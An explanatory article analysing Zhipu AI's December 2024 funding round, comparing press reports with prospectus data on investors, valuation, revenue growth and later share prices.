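# Zhipu AI's three-billion-yuan funding round of December 2024

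## Zhipu and its fundraising before December 2024

Zhipu, in full Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. It has used the name Z.ai abroad since July 2025. Until it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, it depended on private investors. On 17 December 2024 it announced that it had raised a further 3 billion yuan, about $412 million, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Unicorn Zhipu Raises $412 Million for More Firepower* (2024). By then it had been raising money for more than three years, and its valuation had risen from under 400 million yuan to 20 billion.

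The fullest account of those years is the history chapter of Zhipu's prospectus of 30 December 2025, filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange so that the company could sell shares there. The GitHub site saranormous carries a translation. A team with roots at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in June 2019. The founders included Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, both of the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua's computer science department, and Zhang Peng, who became chief executive. The early products used knowledge graphs, which are databases of how people, papers and other things relate to one another. In 2020 the company began work on GLM, short for General Language Model. The name now covers its whole family of models, including GLM-10B (2021), GLM-130B (2022), the ChatGLM chat models (2023) and GLM-4 (2024). Most of its revenue came from installing these models on customers' own computers,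 which brought in 112.6 million of the 124.5 million yuan total in 2023.

Zhipu was one of six Chinese start-ups that the press nicknamed the "AI tigers". The others were Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun. All six were unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion). Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) described Zhipu as the country's oldest and largest AI unicorn.

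### Why Zhipu kept raising money

Zhipu lost 143.7 million yuan in 2022 and 788.0 million in 2023, according to the summary chapter of its listing document. Most of the increase in losses came from research and development spending, which rose from 84.4 million yuan to 528.9 million, more than four times the company's 2023 revenue. Zhipu attributes the higher spending to a larger research team, computing services bought from outside suppliers, and computing hardware.

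A model developer has to pay for much of this before it has anything to sell, and again for each new model. Zhipu released a major new model every year from 2021 to 2024, so these costs recurred.

The money from a funding round did not last long either. Zhipu's cash burn rate, the average cash it used each month, rose from 3.0 million yuan in 2022 to 105.9 million in 2023. The company finished 2023 with 1,249.2 million yuan in cash. Not counting any short-term investments it could have sold, that was enough for about twelve months if spending stopped growing, and there was little reason to expect that it would.

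### How a private funding round works

A private company usually raises money by creating new shares and selling them to investors at a negotiated price. Suppose investors agree that a company with 8 million shares is worth 80 million yuan, or 10 yuan a share, before they put money in. This is its pre-money valuation. They then buy 2 million new shares for 20 million yuan. The company now has 10 million shares and 20 million yuan more in cash, so its post-money valuation is 100 million yuan and the new investors own 20% of it. If 80 million yuan had been the post-money valuation, the same investment would have bought them 25%. Reporters often give a valuation without saying which kind it is.

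A share transfer can look much like a sale of new shares from outside, because a new investor pays for a stake in both cases. But if a company's founder sells 2 million existing shares for 20 million yuan, the founder gets the money and the company has nothing more to spend. In October 2023 CAS Star, a Zhipu shareholder since the company's founding, transferred part of its stake to an investment vehicle of Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. A month later Zhipu completed a sale of new shares to the same vehicle for 150 million yuan. Zhipu received only the second payment, since it got no proceeds from transfers between shareholders, according to its prospectus.

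Until March 2025 Zhipu was a limited liability company, and its owners held portions of its "registered capital", a nominal sum that has little to do with the price they paid. According to the prospectus, a Beijing city fund paid 200 million yuan for 465,090 yuan of registered capital. Shen, in *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders*, reported from a corporate database that the fund had put in 465,090 yuan for a stake of 1.49%, which would value the whole company at about 31 million yuan, far too little for a unicorn.

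Investors also differ in what they want. A venture capital firm such as Legend Capital, which had backed Zhipu since its early rounds, mainly hopes to sell its stake later for more than it paid. A strategic investor expects business benefits as well as a financial return. For instance, an internet company may want a supplier of models for its own services. State capital is money from companies or funds that central or local government owns or controls. The Beijing fund in Shen's report is a clear example, because 99% of its money came from a city government guidance fund. The Social Security Zhongguancun Innovation Fund, one of Zhipu's regular backers, is harder to classify. It gets about 98% of its money from the council that runs China's national social security fund, but Legend Capital manages it, so it could count as state money based on its ownership or as venture capital based on its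 management.

Zhipu's investors had redemption rights, which let them make the company buy back their shares under agreed conditions. Zhipu therefore recorded these shares as a debt, under the heading "financial instruments issued to investors". The debt was due to turn into ordinary equity once the company listed. Its growth over time added to the company's losses without using any cash, and accounted for 161.5 million yuan of the 788.0 million yuan loss in 2023. Day-to-day operations used 648.0 million yuan in cash that year.

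### The rounds from 2021 to September 2024

In the first round in the prospectus, agreed in April 2021, an investor called Innovation Zhiyuan paid for its stake entirely with intellectual property, which appraisers valued at 20.4 million yuan. Eight investors then put in a total of 152 million yuan in a series A. A long series B followed, which Zhipu split into numbered parts. The table gives the first five, with their completion dates and the sums in millions of yuan.

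| Series | Completed | New money | Pre-money valuation | Largest investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | February 2023 | 208.0 | 1,900 | Legend Capital (125.0), Qiming Venture Partners (83.0) |
| B2 | August 2023 | 410.1 | 2,580 | Meituan (300.0) |
| B3 | January 2024 | 609.0 | 3,850 | Capital Today (255.3), Ant Group (150.0) |
| B4 | August 2024 | 1,228.8 | 6,000 | Tencent (200.0), Beijing Shunying (150.0) |
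| B5 | November 2024 | 1,358.9 | 12,000 | Ant Group (400.0), Prosperity7 (213.0) |

Zhipu attributes the rising prices mostly to its product releases. For example, it credits the increase between the B2 and B3 rounds to the launch of ChatGLM in March 2023.

In October 2023 the press reported that Zhipu had raised about 2.5 billion yuan (some $350 million) that year from a group that included Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Ant Group, Xiaomi and the venture capital firm HongShan. No single series in the table is close to that size. B2, B3 and B4 together come to 2,247.9 million yuan, so the reported sum was probably a running total over several deals, some of them still incomplete. The cash-flow statement in Zhipu's listing document gives the total some support, showing a net 2,463.0 million yuan from financing in 2023. That figure also includes borrowing, but it suggests that 2.5 billion was roughly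 right as a measure of money received.

The reports of the next round are less reliable. News broke on 31 May 2024 that Prosperity7, a venture capital fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, had joined a $400 million financing. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi Fund Joins $400 Million Financing for China AI Firm Zhipu* (2024) valued Zhipu at about $3 billion and called the fund the first known foreign backer of a major Chinese generative AI company. The valuation came from people who would not be named because the deal was not yet public. The Financial Times reported much the same from its own sources, and Zawya's summary of that report, *Aramco Ventures unit invests in $400mln funding round of China's Zhipu AI*, adds that Prosperity7 was a minority investor.

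The prospectus lists Prosperity7 as an investor in series B5, with 213.0 million yuan, about $30 million at the exchange rate of the time. Ant Group invested nearly twice as much. The whole series raised 1,358.9 million yuan (roughly $190 million), less than half of what the press had reported. The valuation was also lower than reported, at 12.0 billion yuan before the new money and 13.4 billion after it, both between $1.6 billion and $1.9 billion.

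The origin of the $400 million figure is unclear. Zhipu raised about $360 million across B4 and B5, both completed in the second half of 2024, so the sources may have added more than one series together. The $3 billion figure is close to the price of the next round, and talks on that price may already have started. Both explanations are guesses. The prospectus does rule out the account in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Unicorn Zhipu AI Secures Major Funding Amid Competitive Landscape*, which cited reports that Prosperity7 itself invested the full $400 million.

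Zhongguancun Science City, a state-backed investment company in Haidian, the Beijing district where Tsinghua has its campus, led Zhipu's September 2024 funding round. It invested through a fund that gets 99% of its money from another Haidian company, and the district's state-asset regulator ultimately controls both. Zhang (2024), in *China's Zhipu AI Gets USD2.8 Billion Valuation After Latest Fundraiser*, reported that the lead investor valued Zhipu at about 20 billion yuan. Zhipu did not disclose how much it raised, but reports put the sum in the billions of yuan.

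Zhang's report does not specify whether the 20 billion yuan valuation included the new money. China Money Network called it a pre-investment valuation, and the prospectus gives a pre-money figure of 19,999.99 million yuan. In December, Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Raises USD412 Million in Latest Fundraiser* described the September round as "reaching a valuation of about CNY20 billion", which most readers would probably take to include the new money.

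Zhongguancun Science City announced its investment at a valuation of 20 billion yuan in September, yet Zhipu completed series B5, at 12 billion, only in November. This probably reflects paperwork running months behind the deals rather than a 40% discount for the B5 investors. Shen dates the Beijing city fund's investment to 1 November from the corporate records, but also mentions local media reports that the same fund had already invested in March. If those reports are right, the B5 investors had probably settled their price in the spring, before the September round.

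The same delay applies to the September money. Zhongguancun Science City contributed 500 million yuan of it, which the prospectus places in a series called B6-1. Zhipu completed that series in December 2024, the month it announced that it had raised 3 billion yuan.

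## What was announced, and who invested

Zhipu announced the funding round in a statement on Tuesday 17 December 2024. The Chinese technology site 36Kr reported it, and TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, based its story on 36Kr's. Bloomberg, Yicai Global and China Daily also ran short reports. The coverage gives only a few facts about the round: Zhipu had raised 3 billion yuan from investors including strategic investors, state capital and existing shareholders, and the money would go into its GLM models.

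### One statement, several reports

The reports agree, but they are good evidence only of what Zhipu said, because nearly everything in them comes from the company. Bloomberg and Yicai Global both cite its announcement. *Chinese large model player Zhipu AI raises $420m* (Cheng, 2024), in China Daily, cites the company for its description of the investors and the use of the money. TechNode cites 36Kr, but its sentence about what the money is for is so close to Cheng's that 36Kr was probably also working from Zhipu's text. Lee's *BRIEF*, a short item for the business site Bamboo Works, adds some background from the Chinese financial outlet Caixin. None of these reports quotes an investor or anyone else outside Zhipu who could confirm the deal.

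Cheng puts the round at $420 million and Bloomberg at $412 million, but both figures are conversions of the same 3 billion yuan.

Cheng and TechNode give the most detail on how Zhipu would use the money. They report that it would improve its base model so that the model could move from answering simple questions to complex, multimodal tasks, which involve images, sound or video as well as text. Lee mentions only the development of the company's "domestic large model technology". Zhipu was already doing this work. In 2024 it had released GLM-4V, which interprets images, CogVideoX, which generates video, and GLM-4-Voice, which generates speech. The stated purpose was therefore to continue existing research, and the reports mention no new project or deadline.

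The December 2024 reports also don't say how Zhipu would divide the money between computing, staff and sales. That would have been more informative than a promise of better models, which could mean renting chips for one big training run or paying several hundred researchers for a few years. By comparison, Zhipu gave a coarse breakdown in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. It assigned about 70% of the net proceeds to research and development on its large models, and about 10% each to the platform through which it sells access to them, to business partnerships and strategic investments, and to working capital.

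### The investors behind the announcement

The December reports name only one investor in the new round, Legend Capital, which TechNode calls by its Chinese name, Junlian Capital. The following March, Caixin's *Zhipu AI Raises 1 Billion Yuan* (2025) still described the others only as "several strategic partners and state-owned capital".

The prospectus lists two series of new shares that Zhipu completed in December 2024, B6-1 and B6-2, and gives the name of each subscriber and the amount it paid.

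| Investor | Series | Paid (million yuan) | In an earlier series? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda Fund (Tianjin) | B6-2 | 950.0 | No |
| Zhongguancun Science City (Beijing) | B6-1 | 500.0 | No |
| Daxing Industrial Fund (Beijing) | B6-1 | 300.0 | No |
| Xinglian Zhaoji | B6-1 | 97.0 | Yes |
| Junlian Xiangdao, a Legend Capital fund | B6-1 | 54.3 | Yes |
| Social Security Zhongguancun Innovation Fund | B6-1 | 20.7 | Yes |
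| Total | | 1,922.0 | |

The total is well short of 3 billion yuan, so the table may not list all the investors Zhipu had in mind. It does show how little the announcement disclosed. The last two funds in the table, both managed by Legend Capital, paid exactly 75 million yuan together, or 3.9% of the total. Xinglian Zhaoji, an investment partnership that had backed Zhipu since 2023, paid more than those two funds combined, and the Tianjin fund paid over twelve times their combined amount.

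Cheng writes that existing shareholders, including Legend Capital, "increased their stakes". Legend's funds did gain shares, but their percentage of the company probably fell. Going by the purchases in the prospectus, they held about 6.8% of Zhipu's registered capital before the two December series and about 6.5% afterwards, because they bought too little of the new issues to keep their percentage steady. The wording in TechNode and Caixin, that Legend continued to back the company, is safer.

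#### How much of it was state capital

Three investors that had not joined any earlier series supplied 1,750 million yuan, or 91% of the money in the table. Zhongguancun Science City is state-controlled, and the other two also look like local government funds. One is named after Daxing, a district in the south of Beijing, and its full Chinese name describes it as the district's industrial development fund. The other is named after the Haihe, the river that runs through Tianjin, a large port city next to Beijing.

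The funds' names don't prove who owns them, but two subsidiaries that Zhipu set up also suggest that these were local funds with local aims. Zhipu incorporated Beijing Knowledge Xingyao on 24 September 2024 with a registered capital of 300 million yuan, and Tianjin Knowledge Atlas on 25 October with 950 million. A few weeks later, the Daxing and Haihe funds paid exactly 300 million and 950 million yuan, respectively, for their shares in Zhipu. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and local government funds in China often invest on the understanding that a company will bring business to their area.

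If that is what happened, 1,250 million yuan came with an expectation about where Zhipu would use it. None of the December reports mentions this. But registered capital is a sum that a company's owner commits to pay in, sometimes over several years, so the figures don't show that Zhipu had moved the cash to either subsidiary or spent it there.

#### Where the strategic investors were

None of the six investors in the table is an operating company that might want Zhipu's models for its own products. Meituan, Tencent and Ant Group were investors of that kind in earlier series. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent is among the December subscribers, though Bloomberg's accurate note that both had backed Zhipu the year before could easily suggest that they were.

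It is unclear whom Zhipu meant by "strategic investors". It may have used the term loosely. Yicai Global's version of the announcement counts venture capital firms, state-backed institutions and existing shareholders as strategic investors, whereas Cheng and TechNode treat strategic and state investors as different groups. The loose usage would make some sense, since a district fund that wants an AI company on its territory expects more than a financial return. Alternatively, Zhipu may have counted companies that had agreed to invest but had not yet completed the purchase. Their investments could account for the shortfall against 3 billion yuan.

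### Whether Zhongguancun Science City belongs to September or December

Lee, citing Caixin, calls the December deal Zhipu's second round within six months, after one led by Zhongguancun Science City in September. Yicai Global also treats the September fundraising as a separate deal that was already complete. If so, the 500 million yuan from Zhongguancun Science City belongs to the September round, and the investors in the table contributed only 1,422 million yuan of the December round.

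The prospectus makes this clear separation doubtful. It puts Zhongguancun Science City in the same series as the Daxing fund and Legend Capital. It also records that on 3 September 2024 Zhipu signed an agreement with the investor Tianchuang Capital for a convertible note of 130 million yuan, a loan that later turns into shares. The note became part of the B6 financing in May 2025. Zhang reported the September round three days after Zhipu signed the agreement.

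It seems more likely, then, that Zhipu began one long fundraising in September, and that the press reported it once when the lead investor spoke and again when Zhipu announced a total. Bloomberg described the December statement as announcing the completion of the latest fundraising, which fits this explanation well. But a company can also give two separately negotiated deals the same series number because their terms are the same, so the numbering doesn't prove there was only one fundraising.

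### The government funds that appeared in November

Besides the Beijing city fund, Shen's report of early November 2024 named funds under the Shenzhen and Hubei governments as new shareholders. The report came two months after the September round and six weeks before the December announcement, so some readers may have assumed that these funds invested in one of those two rounds.

The registry figures match a different series, B5. Shen gives Zhipu's registered capital as about 27.91 million yuan before the change and 31.07 million after it, a rise of 3.16 million. The prospectus shows that investors in series B5 subscribed for 3,160,131 yuan of registered capital. Series B5 therefore accounts for the whole increase, which does not include Zhongguancun Science City's subscription or any of the other December subscriptions.

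The other two funds are probably Zhaoshang Shuke, the only series B5 investor in the prospectus with Shenzhen in its name, and a fund for the mobile communications industry, the only one with Hubei in its name. They invested 60 million and 90 million yuan respectively. With the Beijing fund's 200 million, that makes 350 million yuan, about a quarter of the series. Ant Group alone invested more than that. Shen's headline was about government money because those funds were the new names that stood out in the registry, but most of the money in that series came from elsewhere. By contrast, the three local funds supplied nine-tenths of the money in the two December series, so state capital went from one source among several to nearly the only one within about two months of paperwork.

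Zhipu could still have included series B5 in its 3 billion yuan. The company completed B5 only weeks before the announcement, and B5 and the two December series together come to 3,281 million yuan, roughly the announced amount. Cheng's phrase about Legend Capital, "increased their stakes", also slightly supports this. Legend Capital's funds bought heavily in B5, and in November they also bought existing shares from Dr Liu, one of Zhipu's founders, and from a partnership Liu controlled. Over B5 and the December series combined, their holding rose from about 5.4% of the registered capital to 6.5%, so the phrase would be right in both senses.

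The November funds were state investors in Zhipu, but the evidence is against counting them in the round of 17 December, and doing so would probably be reading too much into one verb. The B5 investors bought at a valuation of 12 billion yuan, while Cheng reported a valuation above 20 billion after the new funding. A company that had raised 3,281 million yuan would also be more likely to announce "over 3 billion" than to round down. Series B5 had three parts, but even with one or two of them left out, the closest total with the December series is 3,191 million. And Prosperity7, the Saudi-owned fund in series B5, had been in the news since May as part of what Bloomberg called "another" funding round.

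### The investors still missing

Without series B5, over a billion yuan of the announced total can't be matched to an investor. Tianchuang Capital is the best candidate for part of that sum. It had committed 130 million yuan before the announcement, through a note that was to convert at the B6 price. The note converted later, so Tianchuang isn't among the December 2024 subscribers, but Zhipu could reasonably have counted the 130 million yuan as money raised.

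Three other investors held convertible notes that became B6 shares in May 2025. They signed their first agreements in January and February 2025, so Zhipu had no signed commitment from them on 17 December, though talks may have been under way. The same applies to the buyers of the other shares that Zhipu issued in May 2025. Some of these buyers could have promised their money before the announcement, and if so they are the obvious candidates for the missing strategic investors. The December subscribers and Tianchuang Capital together account for 2,052 million yuan, so the source of almost a third of the 3 billion remains unidentified.

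## The valuation and the growth figures behind it

Cheng reported that the new funding "moved Zhipu AI's valuation to over 20 billion yuan", which most readers would take to mean a little over 20 billion, including the new 3 billion. Lee, citing Caixin, gives 20 billion as the pre-money valuation of the September round. 36Kr's report of the announcement gives no valuation, so the number may not have been in Zhipu's statement.

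### Before or after the money

The new investors' share of the company depends on whether the 20-billion-yuan valuation includes the money raised. If Zhipu was worth 20 billion yuan before the round, the 3 billion raised brought its value to 23 billion, and the investors received 3/23, or 13.0%. If it was worth 20 billion after the round, it was worth 17 billion before, and they received 15%.

The prospectus shows that the 20 billion yuan valuation excludes the money raised in December. Zhongguancun Science City paid 500 million yuan for 826,211 yuan of registered capital, or 605.17 yuan for each yuan, and every other investor in the two December series paid the same rate. In March 2025 Zhipu had 36,224,375 yuan of registered capital, of which 3,175,953 yuan came from those two series. At the December price, the remaining 33,048,422 yuan comes to 19,999.99 million yuan, which matches the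 pre-money valuation in the prospectus.

The two December series raised 1,922 million yuan for 8.8% of the company, bringing its post-money valuation to 21.9 billion yuan. The full 3 billion would have brought it to 23 billion. By May 2025, when Zhipu closed the last part of series B6, the valuation was 24.4 billion. Cheng's "over 20 billion" is true of all these figures but easy to misread.

The price per share is a better measure than the valuation of how much more expensive Zhipu had become, because a valuation also rises when a company issues more shares. The series B5 investors paid 43.00 yuan a share and the December investors paid 60.52, an increase of 41%, while the valuation rose about 50%, from 13.4 billion yuan after B5 to 20 billion before B6. The share prices are from the prospectus, which restates the earlier rounds to reflect Zhipu's later conversion of each yuan of registered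 capital into ten shares.

The gap comes from about 1.98 million yuan of registered capital that Zhipu includes in the 20 billion yuan valuation. This capital was not in the registry when Shen reported on it in November, and the prospectus names no outside investor for it. Much of it probably went to the two partnerships that hold shares for Zhipu's staff. Their combined holding grew from 1.2 million yuan of registered capital in 2021 to 6.7 million by the listing. Applying the December price to only the registered capital recorded in November gives a pre-money valuation of 18.8 billion yuan.

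Even that figure probably overstates what the company was worth. A valuation is the newest share price multiplied by the total number of shares, as if all shares were alike. Besides redemption rights, Zhipu's investors had a liquidation preference, which puts them ahead of other shareholders if the company fails, and some protection against later share sales at a lower price. The price of 60.52 yuan covered both a share and these protections, so an ordinary share without them, such as a founder's, was presumably worth less.

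### The growth figures against the accounts

Zhipu published growth figures along with the round. According to Cheng, its revenue had more than doubled so far in 2024 compared with 2023, revenue from its API had grown more than 30-fold, and daily token consumption had grown 150-fold. The API lets customers' software send requests to Zhipu's models, and tokens are the fragments of text that the models read and write.

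The accounts in the listing document split revenue into on-premise installations, which run on customers' own computers, and cloud services, which include the API. The full-year figures below are audited, but the first-half figures are not. Each second-half figure is the full-year figure minus the first-half figure. All amounts are in millions of yuan.

| | 2023 | First half 2024 | Second half 2024 | 2024 |
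|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 124.5 | 44.9 | 267.5 | 312.4 |
| On-premise revenue | 112.6 | 26.8 | 237.1 | 263.9 |
| Cloud revenue | 11.9 | 18.1 | 30.4 | 48.5 |
| Cloud gross profit | 3.7 | 5.2 | −3.6 | 1.6 |
| Cloud gross margin | 31.0% | 28.6% | −11.7% | 3.4% |

Total revenue did more than double, as claimed. It grew 2.5-fold, so the claim was if anything an understatement, perhaps because the year was not over. But six-sevenths of the revenue came in the second half. Zhipu records on-premise revenue when the customer accepts the finished installation, and customers evidently accepted most of that year's projects after June. The investors who settled on a valuation of 20 billion yuan in September therefore had accounts for only a weak first half, and were probably relying on signed contracts or on Zhipu's own forecast for the rest of the year.

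#### Thirtyfold or fourfold

The claim of 30-fold API growth could be true even though total cloud revenue grew only about fourfold, because the cloud category also includes subscriptions. But it can be true of full years only if the API was a minor part of a small cloud business in 2023. Even if the API had brought in all 48.5 million yuan of cloud revenue in 2024, 30-fold growth would mean that it brought in at most 1.6 million in 2023.

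Zhipu may instead have compared a recent month with the same month a year earlier. When sales are climbing quickly, that gives a much larger multiple than comparing whole years. The phrase in Cheng's report, "year-over-year", fits both methods.

Most of Zhipu's revenue growth in 2024 came from installing models for individual customers rather than from its API. On-premise revenue rose by 151.3 million yuan, about four-fifths of the total increase, while cloud revenue rose by 36.6 million.

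Lee's version of the claim is less careful because it attributes the 30-fold growth to revenue from Zhipu's "MaaS platform" (model as a service). In the listing document, Zhipu counts all of its revenue, including on-premise work, as coming from that platform, and by that definition the growth was 2.5-fold. Both reports also mention 700,000 enterprise and developer users. The whole year's cloud revenue comes to 69 yuan (less than $10) per user, so most probably paid nothing.

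#### Whether the price cuts caused a loss

If token consumption grew 150-fold while API revenue grew 30-fold, Zhipu was earning about a fifth as much per token as before. This assumes that both figures cover the same period and the same traffic, which the reports don't confirm. Still, a large fall in revenue per token would be plausible. Cheng mentions a price war in mid-2024, and Lee writes that the growth followed large cuts in Zhipu's API prices.

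A Zhipu executive said that the price cuts had caused no loss. The full-year accounts narrowly support this, with the cloud gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) falling from 31.0% to 3.4% but staying positive. Nearly all of that fall came after June. In the second half of 2024, the cloud business took in 30.4 million yuan and had direct costs of 33.9 million, so it lost money even before research, marketing and office costs.

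The executive could still have been right in a narrower sense. Direct costs include wages and depreciation as well as computing, so a customer's request may bring in more than the computing it uses while the service as a whole loses money. The second-half figures may also exaggerate the fall in margin if Zhipu moved costs between categories when it closed its books for the year. But the margin did not recover in the first half of 2025, when it was −0.4%. Growth in a service sold at about cost is a poor reason to pay a high price for the company, unless costs later fall faster than prices.

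### Paying 64 times revenue

The valuation of 20 billion yuan was about 64 times Zhipu's 2024 revenue and about 161 times its revenue for 2023, the last full year for which accounts could have existed at the time. Investors often use revenue multiples for young companies because there are no profits to compare with the price. These multiples don't show how much of its revenue a company will keep as profit, and Zhipu was spending many times its revenue.

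The main argument for such a high valuation is growth. Revenue more than doubled in both 2023 and 2024. If it grew 2.5-fold in each of the next two years, it would reach nearly 2 billion yuan in 2026, and the valuation would be only about ten times that.

In Zhipu's listing document, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimates that businesses and public bodies in China spent 4.7 billion yuan on large language models in 2024 and will spend 90.4 billion in 2030. Zhipu had 6.6% of the market in 2024. If it kept that share of institutional spending, its revenue in 2030 would be about 6 billion yuan. An investor who wanted a return of 20% a year would need the valuation to rise from 20 billion yuan to about 60 billion by then, or ten times that revenue. It would have to rise further to make up for the new shares Zhipu would sell along the way. That would be a steep rise, but not an absurd one if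 Zhipu were still growing fast in 2030. The forecast calls for some caution, because it comes from a consultant working on Zhipu's listing and the 2024 investors didn't have it.

After the listing, 广发证券 (GF Securities), in *深耕 AI 大模型领域，各场景落地拓展业务边界* (2026), expected research spending to fall quickly as a share of revenue because of cheaper computing, more efficient model designs and more mature products.

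On-premise work made up 84.5% of Zhipu's revenue in 2024, and investors don't usually pay high multiples for that kind of revenue. A customer who has accepted an installation may not need another for some time, whereas a software company with thousands of subscribers can expect most of them to pay again next year. Zhipu's five largest customers accounted for 45.5% of its revenue. The cloud business was closer to the subscription model, but it was small and barely covered its direct costs. The valuation was about 114 times the whole company's gross profit of 175.9 million yuan.

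Local government funds supplied most of the December money, and a fund that wants Zhipu to bring business to its area can reasonably pay more than the shares alone are worth to it. The other buyers already owned shares and invested comparatively little. So the 20 billion yuan valuation had very little support from new investors who cared only about the return.

A valuation of 64 times revenue is hard to justify on the accounts alone. It makes more sense as a bet on a small chance that Zhipu would become enormously valuable, which is how venture investors tend to think about such companies.

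### What later buyers paid

The table shows the price per share in later deals, adjusted for the ten-for-one share split. The last column shows that price multiplied by Zhipu's total number of shares, including any new ones.

| Date | Deal | Price per share | Value of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Series B6-1 and B6-2 | 60.52 yuan | 21.9 billion yuan |
| May 2025 | Rest of series B6 | 60.52 yuan | 24.4 billion yuan |
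| August 2025 | Sales between shareholders | mostly 48.41 yuan | 19.5 billion yuan |
| January 2026 | Hong Kong listing | HK$116.20 | HK$51.8 billion |
| July 2026 | Sale of new shares | HK$1,588 | HK$739 billion |

The price did not rise for the first eight months. In August 2025 several early investors sold part of their holdings, most of them for about 20% less than the December investors had paid. (One stake sold at 6.65 yuan a share, the original series A price, so that was probably not an ordinary sale.) Buyers of existing shares often get a discount, and these buyers could not count on redemption rights, which Zhipu's investors had given up in June so that it could apply to list. The discount is still informative because Zhipu did not negotiate these deals. The discounted price implies a value slightly below 20 billion yuan for the whole company.

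Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported a listing price of HK$116.20 a share and a valuation of HK$51.8 billion, while the South China Morning Post put the valuation at HK$51.16 billion. The lower figure covers the shares that Zhipu was certain to have after the listing, and the higher one adds those it could sell if demand was strong. In yuan, the listing price was about 74% above the December 2024 price.

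The shares then rose sharply, and on 22 June Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* that the company's market value had passed HK$1 trillion, or about HK$2,240 a share. In July Zhipu sold new shares for about HK$31.41 billion ($4 billion), according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it. Lei Diwang's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026) reports that the company sold 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 each, or 4.25% of the enlarged company. That price was more than 20 times what the December 2024 investors had paid, but about 29% below the share price three weeks earlier.

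The June total is an unreliable guide to Zhipu's value in December 2026. Zhipu's monthly return to the exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists 487.6 million shares at the end of November, so each HK$100 on the share price adds about HK$49 billion to the company's value. The return also lists bonds convertible into shares at HK$892.50 per share, under an authority that shareholders gave on 22 June. Companies normally set a conversion price above the market price at the time, so the shares had probably fallen a long way at some point after July. They were still moving sharply in December, when 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026) reported a 20% rise on the morning of the 4th.

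The December 2024 investors have not been able to sell their shares. Chinese law bars everyone who held shares before the listing from selling for twelve months, until January 2027. At the July price, the Tianjin fund's shares were worth about HK$25 billion on paper, against the 950 million yuan it had paid. The same rule helps to explain why the price moves so much. At the listing, only 11.7 million shares, under 3% of the company, were free of any restriction on sale, so a fairly small number of buyers can push up the value of the whole company.

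#### Why the rise doesn't vindicate the 2024 price

With hindsight, 20 billion yuan was a cheap valuation for Zhipu, but the investors had to decide on what they knew in 2024. Suppose Zhipu had a one in 20 chance of becoming worth 400 billion yuan, and would otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring the time value of money, a fair valuation would have been 20 billion. If the chance was only one in 50, a fair valuation would have been 8 billion, and the investors paid far too much. A company that succeeds ends up worth 400 billion in both cases, so one company's success is only weak evidence that the odds were one in 20 rather than one in 50.

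Much of what moved the price also happened later. A month after the announcement, the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American technology. GLM-5.2, the model behind the jump in June 2026, came a year and a half after the round. In 2024, no one could be sure which of the "AI tigers" would keep competing. Caixin's report on the listing describes how Baichuan and 01.AI had cut back on building large general models and turned to products for particular industries. A fair test of 2024 prices would also have to include what investors paid for those companies.

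## How much money arrived, and what it paid for

Zhipu's accounts show about 3 billion yuan of new money from investors for the whole of 2024, but the rounds that the press reported that year add up to nearly twice as much. The round reported in May was worth $400 million, or about 2.9 billion yuan, and Zhipu announced another 3 billion yuan on 17 December. Together they come to about 5.9 billion yuan, not counting the September round, whose size Zhipu did not disclose.

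### Finding the new money in the accounts

Zhipu's accounts record the investors' money as a debt because the investors had redemption rights. If Zhipu failed to list by February 2028, they could demand their money back with interest of up to 12% a year. The debt rose by 3,497.1 million yuan in 2024, of which 468.9 million came from these terms rather than from new investment. The remaining 3,028.2 million matches the figure for additions in Note 26 of the accountants' report.

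A small part of the additions brought Zhipu no cash either. When an investor buys existing shares and those shares gain redemption rights, Zhipu has to record a new debt even though the money goes to the seller. The table also excludes these shares. Amounts are in millions of yuan.

| | 2023 | 2024 | First half 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the debt to investors | 2,721.9 | 3,497.1 | 2,887.8 |
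| Growth of the existing debt | 161.5 | 468.9 | 429.3 |
| Existing shares that gained redemption rights | 18.8 | 41.0 | 0 |
| New money for new shares | 2,541.7 | 2,987.2 | 2,458.5 |

The 2023 figure is close to the 2.5 billion yuan the press reported that October. The figure for the first half of 2025 is made up of 1,625.0 million yuan in cash and 833.5 million in convertible notes that became shares. It is within 4 million of what the prospectus lists for the last parts of series B6, and the difference comes from the notes' change in value. From 2022 to June 2025, the accounts show about 8.19 billion yuan of new money, almost exactly the combined total of series B1 to B6. Zhipu's records agree with each other, so the problem lies in the announced and reported sums.

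The cash-flow figures also show a total of about 3 billion yuan for the year. Investors paid 3,019.6 million yuan in cash for shares in 2024, and Tianchuang Capital paid another 130 million for its convertible note. Net cash from financing was higher, at 3,312.1 million, because it also includes loans and other financing, minus lease payments.

Of that net figure, 816.3 million yuan came in the first half of the year and 2,495.7 million in the second. Adding back the second half's lease payments raises the second-half amount to about 2.6 billion. So Zhipu almost certainly did not receive 3 billion yuan from investors between July and December, let alone in December.

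### Why the announced sums are larger

Zhipu completed share sales worth 4,661.7 million yuan in 2024, but it had already recorded about 1,675 million of that in 2023. A round that the press reported as new in 2024 could therefore include money that Zhipu had received, and perhaps spent, the year before.

Share transfers explain very little. The 41.0 million yuan in the table is consistent with what Legend Capital's funds paid for existing shares in November 2024, at about 20% below the series B5 price. The other 2024 transfers in the prospectus moved shares between companies in the same group.

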